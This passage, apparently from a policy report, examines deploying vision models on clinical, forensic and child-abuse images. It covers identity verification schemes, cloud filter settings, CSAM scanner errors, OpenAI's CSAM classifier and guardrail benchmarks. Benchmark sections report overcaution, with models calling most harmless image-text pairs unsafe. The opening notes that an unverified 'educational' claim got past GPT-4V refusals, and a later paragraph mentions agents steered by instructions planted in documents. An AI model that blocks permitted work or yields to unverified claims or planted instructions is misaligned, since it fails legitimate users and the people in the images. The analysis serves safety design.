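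A claimed context can change a model's response. The German radiologists got past some of GPT-4V's refusals by saying that their question was educational. They were telling the truth, but the same claim would presumably have worked for anyone, even someone who was lying.

The operator's instructions are somewhat better evidence because they belong to an account that the provider can close. But developers usually don't have to prove that the service they describe exists before they open an account. An operator could also require a password. *SudoLM* (2024), for example, trained a model to discuss restricted subjects in detail only when the prompt contained a secret key. But a key proves only that the user has it. If an employee posts it online, anyone can use it, and replacing it may require retraining the model.

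A model can also apply the wrong permissions when a user's claimed role is true. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models respected rules about which parts of a database each role could read. Adding a separate step that checked each query against the policy let fewer forbidden queries through. The experiment involved no images, but it suggests that an operator shouldn't leave the permission check to the model that writes the answer.

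### How much a check reduces the risk

In an invented example, 1 requester in 100 is malicious, and 90% of both honest and malicious requesters claim to be doctors. If a system admits only those who make the claim, 1 in 100 of the people it admits will still be malicious. If it also runs a check that passes 95% of the honest claimants and 5% of the malicious ones, that share falls to about 1 in 1,900.

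| Per 100,000 requesters | Malicious, admitted | Honest, admitted | Malicious share of those admitted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No condition | 1,000 | 99,000 | 1% |
| Must claim to be a doctor | 900 | 89,100 | 1% |
| Must pass the check | 50 | 94,050 | about 0.05% |

The calculation is the same as for the filter's flags in the clinic example, with pass rates in place of flag rates. How much the risk changes depends only on the ratio of the malicious pass rate to the honest pass rate. The ratio is 1 to 1 for the claim, which leaves the risk unchanged, and 1 to 19 for the check, which lowers it.

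Requiring a claim can even be worse than setting no condition. Malicious users will soon learn which sentence works, while many doctors will type their question without saying they are doctors. If only 45% of honest requesters made the claim, the malicious share among those who made it would roughly double, to 2%.

Allowing repeated attempts also weakens a check. A malicious applicant with a 5% chance of passing each time has about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts. If everyone could try ten times, the malicious share would rise to about 0.4%, eight times the original share. Real attempts aren't fully independent, because a provider can recognise the same face or document. But the added risk explains why providers are wary of retries, even though honest applicants who fail because of a technical fault badly need them.

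### Approval to change Microsoft's or Google's filters

For operators who work with explicit images, the most relevant approvals are those that let a customer switch off a cloud company's filters.

Microsoft's filters sort content into violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm, and rate its severity as safe, low, medium or high. By default they block content rated medium or high. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, any customer can relax them to block only content rated high. Customers need approval to switch the filters off or have them label content without blocking it. A dermatology service might manage with the relaxed setting, but a forensic laboratory probably couldn't, because photographs of homicides are likely to be rated high for violence.

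Microsoft accepts applications only from customers that have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme. According to the documentation for the older version of its portal, "it is not possible to become a managed customer" currently. Applicants therefore need the right commercial relationship before Microsoft considers their purpose. Microsoft has a separate form for government customers, which may suit a police laboratory but not an independent expert.

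In November 2025, a user asked on a Microsoft forum how to remove the filters for a service that investigates cold cases, because they still caused problems at their lowest setting (van Halen, 2025, *Modified Content Filters / Managed Customer access*). A Microsoft moderator replied that some protections, including those against sexual content involving minors and explicit acts of violence, stay on for every customer, even for forensic analysis. According to Microsoft's documentation, however, approved customers have full control over the violence filter. The documentation is probably more reliable, but an investigator might have to finish the application to find out. A review takes about ten business days, according to a message posted in *Regarding the review status of the Azure OpenAI opt-out application* (坂井, 2025).

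An operator can choose a different filter for each text request, but requests with images get the default filter. A hospital that wanted relaxed filtering for its wound photographs would have to set up a separate deployment with its own filter.

Google asks for less. According to its *Safety and content filters*, the adjustable filters for hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material and dangerous content in answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models are off by default. Its *Gemini for safety filtering and content moderation* advises moderators to turn these filters off so that they don't interfere with the work.

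Google does restrict another setting, BLOCK_NONE, which also stops the blocking but returns the filter's scores. According to an error message quoted in an older forum thread, *Trying to understand purpose and safeguards around safety settings*, customers can get access either through approval from a Google account team or by switching to monthly invoices. Switching to invoices doesn't verify that a customer is a moderator.

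Customers cannot turn off Google's filters for CSAM and sensitive personal information. The personal information filter could obstruct an examiner who wants a model to transcribe an identity card found on a seized phone. Google also tells moderators not to use Gemini to detect CSAM and directs them to specialised tools.

Amazon leaves more of the choice to its customers, who can set the strength of the image filter for each category, including to "None" (AWS, *Block harmful images with content filters*).

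### What trusted-access programmes ask for

Providers ask for much more in their programmes for relaxing safeguards on cyberattacks or biology. These programmes don't cover clinical or forensic images, but one that did could easily have similar conditions.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, has three tiers. An individual researcher can apply only for the lowest, which covers defensive work. The researcher needs a physical government photo ID and may also need to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic aims to decide these applications in two days.

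The second tier, for authorised attacks on systems, is open only to organisations and has a limit of 75 users. Applicants confirm that they have certain security controls, including background checks, and provide evidence of their work. A small testing firm without an official accreditation can still qualify if it has:

- a business registration at least one year old
- public information about its testing services
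- at least two testers with relevant certificates
- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.

Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, so a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks, though reviews are taking longer because of demand. The third tier covers critical systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications together with the US government.

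A similar list could work for image analysis. A small forensic practice could show its business registration, a named expert's qualifications and a redacted court report. That seems fairer than Microsoft's requirement for an account manager, because the practice can qualify by doing good work.

Even for approved users, Anthropic forbids extortion, election interference, attacks that overwhelm a service with traffic, and any request with a stated malicious purpose. It also warns them that its safeguards may still block permitted work.

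OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, requires individuals to have a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device that proves the user's presence at sign-in. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes a government ID check and a know-your-customer check, like those banks run on new clients. Daybreak isn't available in every region, and approved users may still run into refusals and blocks.

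OpenAI also forbids members of the programme to pass their access on to customers or other outside users, so a hospital that ran its own dermatology assistant could qualify, but a firm that sold image-reading software to fifty hospitals could not. Anthropic has a separate approval for work done for clients. It covers services whose staff use the model and send the customer only finished, reviewed work. It also covers some products whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output. It doesn't yet cover products that customers can prompt freely, which is what many clinicians would want.

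The contract can also be expensive. If someone uses a customer's approved credentials in breach of the agreement, OpenAI makes the customer cover third parties' claims, without the usual limits on the customer's liability. A hospital group may have lawyers and insurance for that, but a two-doctor practice could sensibly decline to sign.

### Checking a clinician's licence

In the United States, most checks on clinicians begin with the National Provider Identifier (NPI), a ten-digit number for health care providers. The *NPI Fact Sheet* (2024) from CMS, the federal agency that runs the system, states that having an NPI does not ensure that a provider is licensed. Anyone can search the NPI registry, according to CMS's *National Plan and Provider Enumeration System*. Figure 1, a network where clinicians share medical cases, links to the registry on its sign-up page for anyone who needs to look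 up their number. An impostor can look up a real doctor's number in the same way and use it to sign up, unless the service checks further.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Clinicians* combines the NPI with a licence check by an outside company. The product is free for physicians, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists in the United States. Optometry Times' *New version of ChatGPT launches for clinicians* (2026) reported its launch in April. OpenAI doesn't explain how the outside company checks that the applicant is the clinician named on the licence. If it only compares names and numbers, someone who knows a colleague's details might get in.

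Clinicians who pass the check get clinical search, help with documents and continuing education credits. OpenAI doesn't mention looser filters for clinical photographs in its description, and the product can't generate images. Clinicians must not enter identifiable health information until they sign a business associate agreement, the contract US health privacy law requires when a company handles patients' data. A verified dermatologist may therefore be unable to upload a patient's photograph before signing, and might still run into the ordinary filters afterwards.

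OpenEvidence, an AI tool for searching medical literature, also relies on the NPI. Mayo Clinic's *Does the Library subscribe to Open Evidence?* explains that anyone with an NPI can open a free account and that institutions can't buy a licence. *OpenEvidence outside the US*, by the British competitor iatroX, reports that the terms exclude clinicians in the UK and the EU, whatever their qualifications. Doximity, a professional network, accepts only practising American health professionals and has a separate procedure for those without a medical email address.

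A licence check suits a dermatologist or a forensic pathologist. Crime-scene investigators and content moderators usually have no professional licence to show, so their employer has to vouch for them.

### Signing each request

A licence check at sign-up doesn't show who is using the account six months later. A signed credential can provide fresh evidence with every request.

*Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes the usual design. An issuer, such as a medical board, signs a statement about a clinician. The clinician keeps the statement in a digital wallet and presents it to a verifier, in this case the model's provider. The verifier gets the issuer's public key from a registry, uses it to check the signature, and confirms that the statement isn't on a list of withdrawn credentials. If the board suspends the clinician and updates the list, the clinician's next request fails.

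The clinician can also reveal only part of the statement, so the provider might learn that a currently licensed dermatologist sent the request without learning the person's name. *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026) describes the same advantage for age checks, where a website needs to know that a visitor is over 18 but not their birthday. A nonce, a number used only once, prevents a thief from resending a copy of an old presentation. The drawbacks are mostly practical. Users may need a compatible phone, a wallet app, an internet connection and a way to recover a lost device.

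Current trusted-access schemes have some of these features. An approved Daybreak customer using OpenAI's programming interface must name the access level in each request, or the standard safeguards apply. But the proof lies in the key of an approved project, and the field doesn't show which employee is asking or why. Anthropic likewise attaches its approvals to a workspace within an organisation's account. (A later section covers control after a provider has granted access.)

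A valid signature doesn't prove that a claim is true. A careless issuer can sign a false statement, and a thief with the phone and its passcode can present the owner's credential. Wallets also create new targets for attack, and *AI Identity* (2026) notes that the web standards body W3C published a threat model for them in January 2026. The paper adds that when an AI agent holds the credential, the credential can't show whether someone has manipulated the agent's reasoning. A hospital's agent could sign a request that an attacker had planted in a document it was reading.

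### A licence shows a profession, not a purpose

Google describes a case in which it reported abuse material that an account holder had produced and solicited from children online. Police later found that this person was "in a position of trust as a medical professional" and had used it to abuse patients. Google doesn't name the profession or the country. If the abuser was licensed, they would have passed a licence check.

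Better document checks can't close this gap. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 malicious requesters in the example above are real doctors. A check that caught every impostor would still admit those 50, and the risk among those admitted would stay at about 0.05%. In the case Google describes, the images and the solicitation led to the report, and no credential would have revealed them. For this reason, some limits have to apply to verified professionals too. (The next section covers them, along with OpenAI's conditions for using its CSAM classifier.)

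Evidence about the task is a better guide to a user's purpose than evidence of identity alone. OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research* asks for a research purpose that fits the mission of the applicant's institution, as well as proof of identity, affiliation and authority to apply. Anthropic's attack-testing tier requires in-house and government teams to confirm that someone with authority over the system approves each test in advance. For images, the equivalent would be a referral or case number that the operator's software can match to an open record. A doctor could then submit a photograph of a patient referred to the clinic, but not a photograph from a neighbour's social media page.

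A referral number ties the request to a particular patient and date, which makes it easier for someone else to question the request later. A dishonest doctor can still misuse a real referral.

### Who the checks shut out

A check can fail honest people whose profession nobody doubts. In the forum thread *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a security researcher had held OpenAI's trusted access since April but had to move to a new account because the old one couldn't meet new security requirements. The researcher passed the identity check, but OpenAI's site then displayed a message that it couldn't verify the identity or that the account was ineligible. OpenAI's support staff can't overturn or explain such a decision. In a separate incident, OpenAI apologised for a fault in its verification process and told the affected users to apply again.

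Human-rights investigators may have the most to lose. Some work alone, in regions that a programme doesn't serve, on videos that show killings by the government that issues their identity documents. Even a willing investigator might hesitate to link those documents to an archive of evidence. Depending on the method, identity checks can collect a scan of an ID, a photo or video, and measurements of the face, according to Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use*.

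Patients can't pass a check for professional credentials, although an adult asking about a rash on their own body has as good a reason to show the photograph as any doctor. A clinic could accept the photograph through its own portal and vouch for the request, but that doesn't help people who can't get an appointment.

Failing to check a claimed context can harm the people in the images, who usually have no part in the decision. For example, an impostor could get a forensic service to identify an assault victim from a photograph. A provider with no way to check may also have to exclude everyone. In June 2026, the US government barred foreign users from two of Anthropic's models, and Techzine reports that Anthropic withdrew both from all users because it had no immediate way to verify who they were.

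With the invented numbers, the check stops 950 malicious requesters and turns away 4,950 honest ones. If we ignore its other drawbacks, it does less harm than admitting everyone when admitting a malicious requester is more than about 5 times as harmful as turning away an honest one. If admitting a malicious requester is more than about 1,900 times as harmful, admitting nobody does the least harm.

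Now suppose the check turns away 40% of honest requesters because they live in the wrong country, lack a security key or have no licence. The malicious share of those admitted is still below 0.1%, so a provider that watched only this figure would hardly notice that it had excluded 39,600 honest people. But a malicious admission would now have to be about 42 times as harmful as a wrongful exclusion for the check to be better than no check.

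How much checking is justified depends heavily on what the service can do. A tool that only labels an adult's rash or describes a wound is of little use to an impostor, so a contract with the operator may be enough. A tool that can identify people justifies requiring a verified identity and an open case number, even if some honest investigators have to wait.

Providers can also reduce the need for checks by making their safeguards more precise. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* announced changes that would give health professionals more help with clinical tasks without asking for credentials. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that the update cut biology-related rerouting to another model by about 85%. Anthropic kept its restrictions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, and plans to offer trusted access to researchers in those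 fields.

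## Images of children and the limits no context removes

A vision model can reasonably answer a verified dermatologist's question about an adult's genital rash but refuse the same question from a stranger. A licence or case number changes much less when a picture shows child sexual abuse. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, point out that possessing such images is a crime in most places. A provider that accepted them from a customer could be holding illegal material itself, however good the customer's reasons. The children in the pictures also suffer again each time someone views the images.

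US federal law requires providers to report apparent CSAM to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) once they know about it, but doesn't require them to search for it. In its figures for the first half of 2025, OpenAI says that a report may include the illegal content and information about the user and the child. NCMEC reviews the report and sends it to the police. One user or one picture can lead to several reports, so the number of reports doesn't equal the number of offenders.

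If a model wrongly blocks an image in a dermatology service, the clinician gets no answer. A false accusation of child abuse can bring the police to an innocent family, while a missed image can leave a child with an abuser. Changing the threshold for flagging images reduces one of these two errors but increases the other.

Under US federal law, a nude picture of a child is illegal only if it shows sexually explicit conduct, which includes a "lascivious exhibition" of the genitals, anus or pubic area. An ordinary photograph of nappy rash doesn't meet that definition, and a paediatrician may need to see one. Doctors who specialise in child abuse may have to judge whether a genital injury came from an assault, an accident or a skin disease. Investigators have to examine the illegal images themselves to find out who the child is and whether the abuse is continuing.

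### Two fathers and Google's scanner

In February 2021, a father in San Francisco noticed that his toddler's penis was swollen and hurting. Because of the pandemic, the family arranged a video consultation, and a nurse asked for photographs beforehand. The father, known publicly only as Mark, took them with his phone, and his wife sent them to the nurse. One showed his hands, which he had used to make the swelling easier to see.

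The Independent's *Google accused of sparking 10-month probe into innocent father* reports that two days later, Google disabled Mark's account for "harmful content" that might be illegal. He lost his email, his contacts and the pictures of his son's first years. Because he used Google's mobile service, he also lost his phone number and access to other accounts linked to it. He asked for a review and explained his son's condition, but Google rejected the request.

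Google had also reported him. In December, Mark received a letter from the San Francisco police with copies of the search warrants they had served on Google and his internet provider. The search had taken place in February, within a week of the photographs. The investigator concluded that "no crime occurred". Mark sent Google this finding in a second appeal, and Google permanently deleted the account. He considered suing but decided it was probably not worth $7,000.

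EFF, an American digital rights group, reports that Google's staff looked through Mark's whole collection of family photographs, not just the one the software flagged. Within a day of Mark's case, Google accused Cassio, a father in Houston who had also photographed an infection on his small child's genitals at the request of medical professionals. Google reported him without telling him and closed his account. The Houston police investigated and cleared him.

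EFF writes that the police cleared both men quickly, while The Independent describes an investigation of nearly ten months in San Francisco. The accounts may not conflict, because the police could have reached their conclusion long before they wrote to Mark.

Google told the press that its child-safety reviewers consult paediatricians to help them recognise users who may be seeking medical advice. Those consultations could help a reviewer identify genital swelling or infection, but they can't establish whether a nurse asked for the picture.

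| Step in Mark's case | What Google had | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| The software flags a photograph | The picture | The child's illness, the appointment and the nurse's request |
| Staff review the account | The picture and the family's other photographs | The clinic's side of the story, and the parents', since nobody had asked them |
| Google reports Mark | A photograph and a video it considered suspicious | The same medical facts, so the police had to start without them |
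| Mark's first appeal | His explanation | Possibly confirmation from the clinic |
| Mark's second appeal | The police finding that no crime had occurred | Nothing that bore on his guilt |

At the first three steps, Google lacked the deployment context. A picture of a child's genitals with an adult's hands on them could come from a worried father or an abuser, and the image alone may not show which. By the second appeal, Mark had about the best evidence of innocence an accused person can hope to get. Missing information therefore doesn't explain Google's refusal to restore his account, and a better image model would not have changed that decision.

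A clinic could prevent the earlier mistakes by collecting photographs through its own portal. Parents would take each picture inside the portal's app, which would attach it to an appointment without saving a copy to their photo library. Otherwise, the phone might upload the copy to a cloud service that has no record of the appointment.

Parents who ask a general chatbot about the same swelling take a similar risk. OpenAI compares uploads with fingerprints of known CSAM and uses a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, to look for new material. A parent can't prove a medical purpose by typing an explanation, but a chatbot can still help if the parent describes the swelling, the pain and the child's age. It could suggest this before anyone uploads a photograph. It should also explain when the child needs a doctor quickly, since a refusal that mentions only the content policy might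 delay treatment.

Nobody outside the companies knows how often such mistakes happen. EFF thinks Google may have wrongly accused hundreds or thousands of people, but it bases that on the amount of material Google scans, not on a count. EFF also cites firmer figures from LinkedIn, which reviewed 75 accounts reported to European authorities in the second half of 2021 because their files matched known CSAM, and confirmed CSAM in only 31. These errors came from matching files to a database, which people often assume is far more reliable than a classifier's judgement.

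### A dataset that contained abuse images

A scanner can also flag a picture correctly while the company misjudges the person who has it. 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* describes how Mark Russo, a mobile app developer, uploaded a set of AI training images to Google Drive without knowing that it contained CSAM. Several academic papers cite the dataset, and an academic file-sharing site distributed it. Russo's report to a child-safety organisation eventually led to the dataset's removal, but Google had suspended his accounts, a ban he called "devastating", and he couldn't get back into them for months.

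Google had identified illegal material correctly, unlike in the two fathers' cases, but it did not know where the files came from or that Russo had downloaded them unknowingly. Similarly, a Facebook study of 150 accounts reported for alleged CSAM found that 75% had sent the images without malicious intent, for instance out of outrage or as a bad joke, according to EFF. EFF presents this as evidence that the scans are inaccurate, but the software may have classified many of those pictures correctly, and the figure is better evidence that a picture is a poor predictor of a person's motives.

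A provider should therefore decide separately what to do about the image and the account. It has little legal choice about reporting CSAM it finds, but it chooses whether to delete ten years of somebody's email. It could isolate the suspect file and keep the rest of the account intact until the police finish. It could also let a reviewer restore the account if the police find no crime, which Google apparently would not do.

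The greater danger for hospitals and laboratories is that one person's upload cuts off everyone's access. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* recommends that developers send a stable identifier for each user with their requests. If someone uploads something forbidden, OpenAI can trace it to that person and is less likely to disrupt the whole organisation's access. The operator can hash usernames first so that OpenAI doesn't receive them. A children's hospital would have good reason to set up hashed identifiers before it sends its first patient photograph.

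Russo's case is also a warning to researchers who collect pictures of bodies, including those trying to fill the gaps in dermatology datasets. They can't check for CSAM by eye, because that would mean viewing and possessing it. They need fingerprinting software and a list of fingerprints of known CSAM, and not every service offers both. The website that hosts a dataset is better placed to run this check than the laboratories that download copies, and it would need to do so only once. The check would still find only images that someone has already identified as CSAM.

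### OpenAI's classifier of November 2026

New abuse images don't match any existing fingerprint, so companies use classifiers to look for them. A classifier estimates from the picture itself how likely it is to show abuse, so it can make the same mistake Google's software made with the two fathers. NCMEC helped OpenAI train and evaluate its new classifier on restricted material from past cases. Besides its main score, the classifier signals when an image may be AI-generated, which can help reviewers decide what to look at first.

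OpenAI (2026) published a model card with the classifier, covering its definitions, training data and limitations. The evaluation includes offline tests on a fixed set of labelled images, which can measure how many of the abusive images the classifier finds, and online tests on real traffic, which measure how many of its flags are correct. The online result depends on the base rate of abusive images in that traffic.

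OpenAI's best-known result, an estimated 48% cut in flags while finding about the same number of abusive images, comes from images uploaded to ChatGPT, according to AiSeek's *OpenAI image-detection tool cuts human reviews by 48%* (2026). It may not hold for other services. The estimate also doesn't show what share of flags is correct, but it does limit how high that share can be for the older tool. For every 100 images the older tool flags, the new one flags 52 and finds about as many abusive images, so at most about 52 of the older tool's 100 flags can be correct.

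| Abusive images among the older tool's 100 flags | Older tool: share of flags that are right | New classifier: share of its 52 flags that are right |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 5% | about 10% |
| 20 | 20% | about 38% |
| 40 | 40% | about 77% |

All three rows are consistent with the announcement. In the first row, reviewers would still look at about nine innocent pictures for every abusive one, and some of the innocent ones would presumably show people's own children. The improvement is real, but it doesn't justify reporting users automatically. OpenAI itself says that a score can't establish that an image shows abuse and that an expert has to review the image.

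Newsroom America also reports that SafetyKit, an early partner like fal and invideo AI, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. That figure doesn't measure how many of the classifier's flags are wrong.

According to Rodriguez and colleagues, the model card also shows that the classifier's main signal flagged about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. If the test images are representative, the classifier is two and a half to four times as likely to miss an abusive image of a Black child. Rodriguez and colleagues want OpenAI to find the cause and demonstrate an improvement. They add that American racial categories don't measure skin colour or other physical features, so the figures alone don't show what the classifier gets wrong.

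Their overall verdict is favourable, because other developers publish no such figures and could have classifiers that are just as uneven or worse. But they are not entirely detached, since one of them, Camille François, works for ROOST, which makes free moderation software and connected it to the classifier at launch. Still, the disparity they highlight is unflattering to OpenAI and comes from OpenAI's own tests.

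ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) also says that the classifier performs less well on images of the youngest children and that OpenAI has not tested it on video. Both limits matter for the Google cases, which involved small children and, in San Francisco, a video. ROOST has started researching how accurate CSAM detection tools are, and OpenAI has called for shared, independent benchmarks. An outside comparison would be more useful than another company's test of its own product.

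None of these headline figures separates medical photographs from other false flags, so a children's hospital can't use them to estimate how many of its own pictures the classifier would flag. The hospital would need to study the card's definition of abuse material, especially how it classifies non-sexual nudity, and see how the classifier handles legitimate photographs of nappy rash, genital swelling and injuries from falls. As with the clinic's nudity filter, even a small false-flag rate could mean that almost all the images its reviewers see are legitimate photographs of patients.

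### Who may use it, and in what order

OpenAI's classifier is free, but organisations must apply for approval and have a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. ROOST says its software, Coop, is the only free tool that provides both, along with review queues, appeals and records, and organisations can run it on their own computers. A small platform can therefore meet the technical conditions without much money, but it still has to find and support reviewers.

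OpenAI tells developers never to submit known CSAM to its services, and not to send suspected CSAM to its general moderation model. The classifier doesn't work in the mode that returns moderation scores with a model's answer, so an operator has to call it separately.

A sensible system would first compare each upload with fingerprints of known CSAM and send any match to the reporting team, not to any AI service. The approved classifier would then check the remaining images, and a trained person would review those it flagged. The vision model that writes descriptions would receive only images that had passed these checks. If a dermatology service ran its vision model first, the model might describe an abuse image before the classifier identified it.

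A general vision model is the wrong tool for a police laboratory examining child abuse images on a seized phone, even if the laboratory may legally hold them. Investigators can use authorised software on their own computers and have specialists examine what it finds. They might still give a general model a background detail, such as a piece of furniture, if an authorised examiner has first cropped the picture so that no part of the child remains.

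### Testing a model without producing the images

Developers of image generators need to know whether their models can produce CSAM, but testing this directly by prompting for it would be a crime if the model produced any. Runway's *Our Approach to Child Safety* therefore promises testing "to the extent legally permissible".

Some developers test with prompts about adults instead. Stability AI reports that it stress-tested all its generative models during one reporting period with prompts about adult nudity and sexual activity, and found no CSAM-related problems in any of them. This is reassuring if a model can't produce sexual images of adults either, because it probably lacks what it would need to produce sexual images of children. A model that can draw naked adults and clothed children might be able to combine the two, and prompts about adults alone wouldn't show whether it can.

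Runway tries to prevent its models from combining children with sexual content by keeping all sexual content out of their training data, whether it shows minors or adults. A maker of video tools gives up little by doing this, but the same filter could make a general vision model worse at reading clinical photographs.

In November 2025, the British government proposed another solution in an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill. Ministers would designate authorised testers, such as AI developers and the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that works to remove abuse images from the internet. These testers could legally check whether a model could produce CSAM. The proposal also covered extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent.

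The provision would protect only designated testers, so a developer without a designation would gain nothing from it. It would not help a hospital that wanted to send patients' photographs to a vision model, because it covers testing and not clinical use. A test protected in one country could also still be a crime in another, which matters to a company whose safety team and computers are in different countries.

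In the United States, OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* asks states to update their child exploitation laws to cover AI while "encouraging rigorous and robust safety efforts by responsible providers". A tester who faces prosecution would need more than encouragement. The law would have to say exactly who may test, where, and what happens to any image the model produces, because a loosely worded protection would give offenders a ready excuse.

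### Which permissions can vary

Together, these legal and practical constraints suggest the following division between an ordinary service and one that a provider has vetted. National law may narrow it further.

| Activity | Ordinary service | Vetted service or body |
|---|---|---|
| Discuss a child's symptoms from a written description | Yes | Yes |
| Describe a non-sexual clinical photograph of a child's genitals | No | Yes, for a picture from an open referral |
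| Classify a suspected abuse image | No | Yes, with approval, human review and reporting |
| Show a suspected abuse image to a person | No | Only to trained reviewers and the authorities |
| Describe a child in a sexualised way, including in fiction or role-play | No | No |
| Generate or edit a sexualised image of a child | No | No |

The second row is the most debatable. A provider could reasonably let an ordinary service look at a child's forearm or scalp, but a mistake about a genital photograph is much more serious. Excluding these photographs from ordinary services fails honest parents, some of whom have no doctor to call. Their best alternative is a written description or a clinic's portal, and neither is as good as showing someone the problem.

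A referral makes clinical use acceptable because the hospital can confirm the child's age, the appointment and the doctor who asked for the picture. The referral lifts only the ban on nudity. The ban on sexualisation must still apply to doctors, since some abusers are medical professionals. An exemption that lifts both bans repeats the fault in Policy C. If reviewers can't tell whether a picture sexualises a child, the service should withhold it from the model and leave the decision to a specialist.

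The last two rows are the fixed limit. OpenAI's version forbids developers from using its services to "exploit, endanger, or sexualize anyone under the age of 18". This barely affects legitimate work. A paediatrician needs the size, colour and position of a lesion, and a child-abuse doctor needs the shape, site and pattern of a bruise. Neither needs a sexualised description of the child or a new image. A moderator needs a label, and an investigator needs to find the child. GDELT's argument for permissive detection doesn't apply to a sexualised description or edit, which would be new abusive material.

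A statute allows named testers to cause a model to generate a forbidden image under controlled conditions. An operator can't grant that permission through a system's instructions, and a model in a hospital or on a public website should refuse the same request, even from one of those testers.

Rules are harder to set for text that already exists. Police may seize thousands of messages in which an abuser describes a child, and a faithful translation would repeat the abuse. Investigators mostly need names, dates, places and signs that the child is still in danger, which a model can extract without repeating the sexual passages. AiSeek reports that OpenAI plans to offer law enforcement agencies tools that organise long chat records and build timelines, subject to agency approval. If a court needs the exact words, an authorised human translator can supply them.

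## Measuring whether a model follows the policy in force

A hospital that has a written policy and access to a model still has to check whether the model follows the policy. The usual test is a set of images labelled "safe" or "unsafe", scored by the share of labels the model gets right. If nearly every test image with bare skin or blood is labelled "unsafe", a model that blocks all bare skin and blood will score well even though it would be useless in a dermatology clinic.

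*Can't See the Forest for the Trees* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MMSafeAware, a benchmark of 1,500 pairs of an image and a sentence. In 1,000 pairs, the image and sentence are harmless separately but unsafe together. In the other 500, one of the two looks unsafe but the combination is harmless. For example, a request to print a book's first chapter may infringe copyright for one book but be fine for another that is in the public domain.

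The team asked nine models from 2023 and 2024 whether each sentence was safe, given the image. Claude 3 had the highest total score, 66.7%. It recognised almost all the unsafe pairs, but it also called 98.9% of the harmless ones unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would have got the same total, because harmless pairs make up only a third of the score. If both kinds of pair had equal weight, Claude 3 would have scored about 50%. GPT-4V called 36.1% of the ordinary unsafe pairs safe and nearly 60% of the harmless ones unsafe. People judged over 90% of each kind correctly.

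When Wang and colleagues added an instruction to be harmless and answer safely, Gemini 1.5 Pro caught 80.9% of the unsafe pairs, up from 75.0%, but its accuracy on harmless pairs fell from 39.3% to 31.2%. An operator who tested only the unsafe pairs would have recorded an improvement and missed the drop. Gemini 1.5 Pro is an old model, but an operator could make the same mistake in measuring a new one.

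### The Policy Shift Score

Reporting false blocks and false passes separately helps, but it doesn't show whether the model uses the policy it is given, because a model can do fairly well by learning what most policies forbid. A direct test keeps the image the same and changes the policy.

Song and colleagues turned this idea into the Policy Shift Score (PSS). They group a model's answers by image and by risk category, such as nudity. Within each group, they take every pair of policies that require opposite answers. A pair counts as correct only if the model blocks the image under one policy and passes it under the other. The group's score is the share of correct pairs, and the PSS is the average of the group scores.

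If two policies (social media and family) block the earlier photograph of a breast operation and two (a medical reference site and the hospital's own) allow it, pairing each blocking policy with each allowing policy gives four pairs.

| The model's answers | Accuracy | Correct pairs | Group score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Blocks under all four policies | 50% | 0 of 4 | 0 |
| Passes under all four policies | 50% | 0 of 4 | 0 |
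| Makes one error, on a passing policy | 75% | 2 of 4 | 0.5 |
| Makes no errors | 100% | 4 of 4 | 1 |

The group score is *a* × *b*, where *a* is the share of blocking policies the model gets right and *b* is the share of passing policies it gets right. A model that always gives the same answer scores zero, because either *a* or *b* is zero. Tossing a coin for each answer would score 0.25 on average.

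The PSS doesn't distinguish false blocks from false passes. In the example, one error of either kind gives 0.5, although a hospital would care more about false blocks and a family platform more about false passes. An operator needs both error rates alongside the PSS.

### Results on PolicyShiftBench

Song and colleagues built the benchmark PolicyShiftBench around this score. It has 2,000 instances, drawn from 265 images and 28 policies. Each instance combines an image with seven policies, one for each risk category. The correct answer is to block in half of the instances, and all but three of the images appear both in instances where blocking is correct and in instances where it is not.

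The benchmark has two equal parts. The Adaptive split uses 16 policies that the team also used, with different images, to train its own guardrail model, PolicyShiftGuard. The Shift split uses 12 policies that the team kept out of training. The table gives averages over both splits. F1 combines the share of forbidden images a model blocks with the share of its blocks that are correct.

| | Accuracy | F1 | PSS (out of 100) |
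|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Blocking everything (calculated) | 50.0 | 66.7 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 51.4 | 19.6 | 1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3 | 39.8 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2 | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78.1 | 76.9 | 72.1 |

A model that blocked every instance would get a higher F1 than GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, came close to blocking everything. On the Adaptive split, it had an accuracy of 50.0%, an F1 of 65.9 and a PSS of 2.0, which implies that it blocked about 97% of the instances.

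Claude's PSS is below the 25 expected from random guessing, though its accuracy is better than random. It seems to have given the same answer under both policies in most pairs, and every such pair scores zero. Letting the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B reason before it answered raised its PSS from 18.6 to 29.8, but increased the time per image from about 0.1 seconds to 13.

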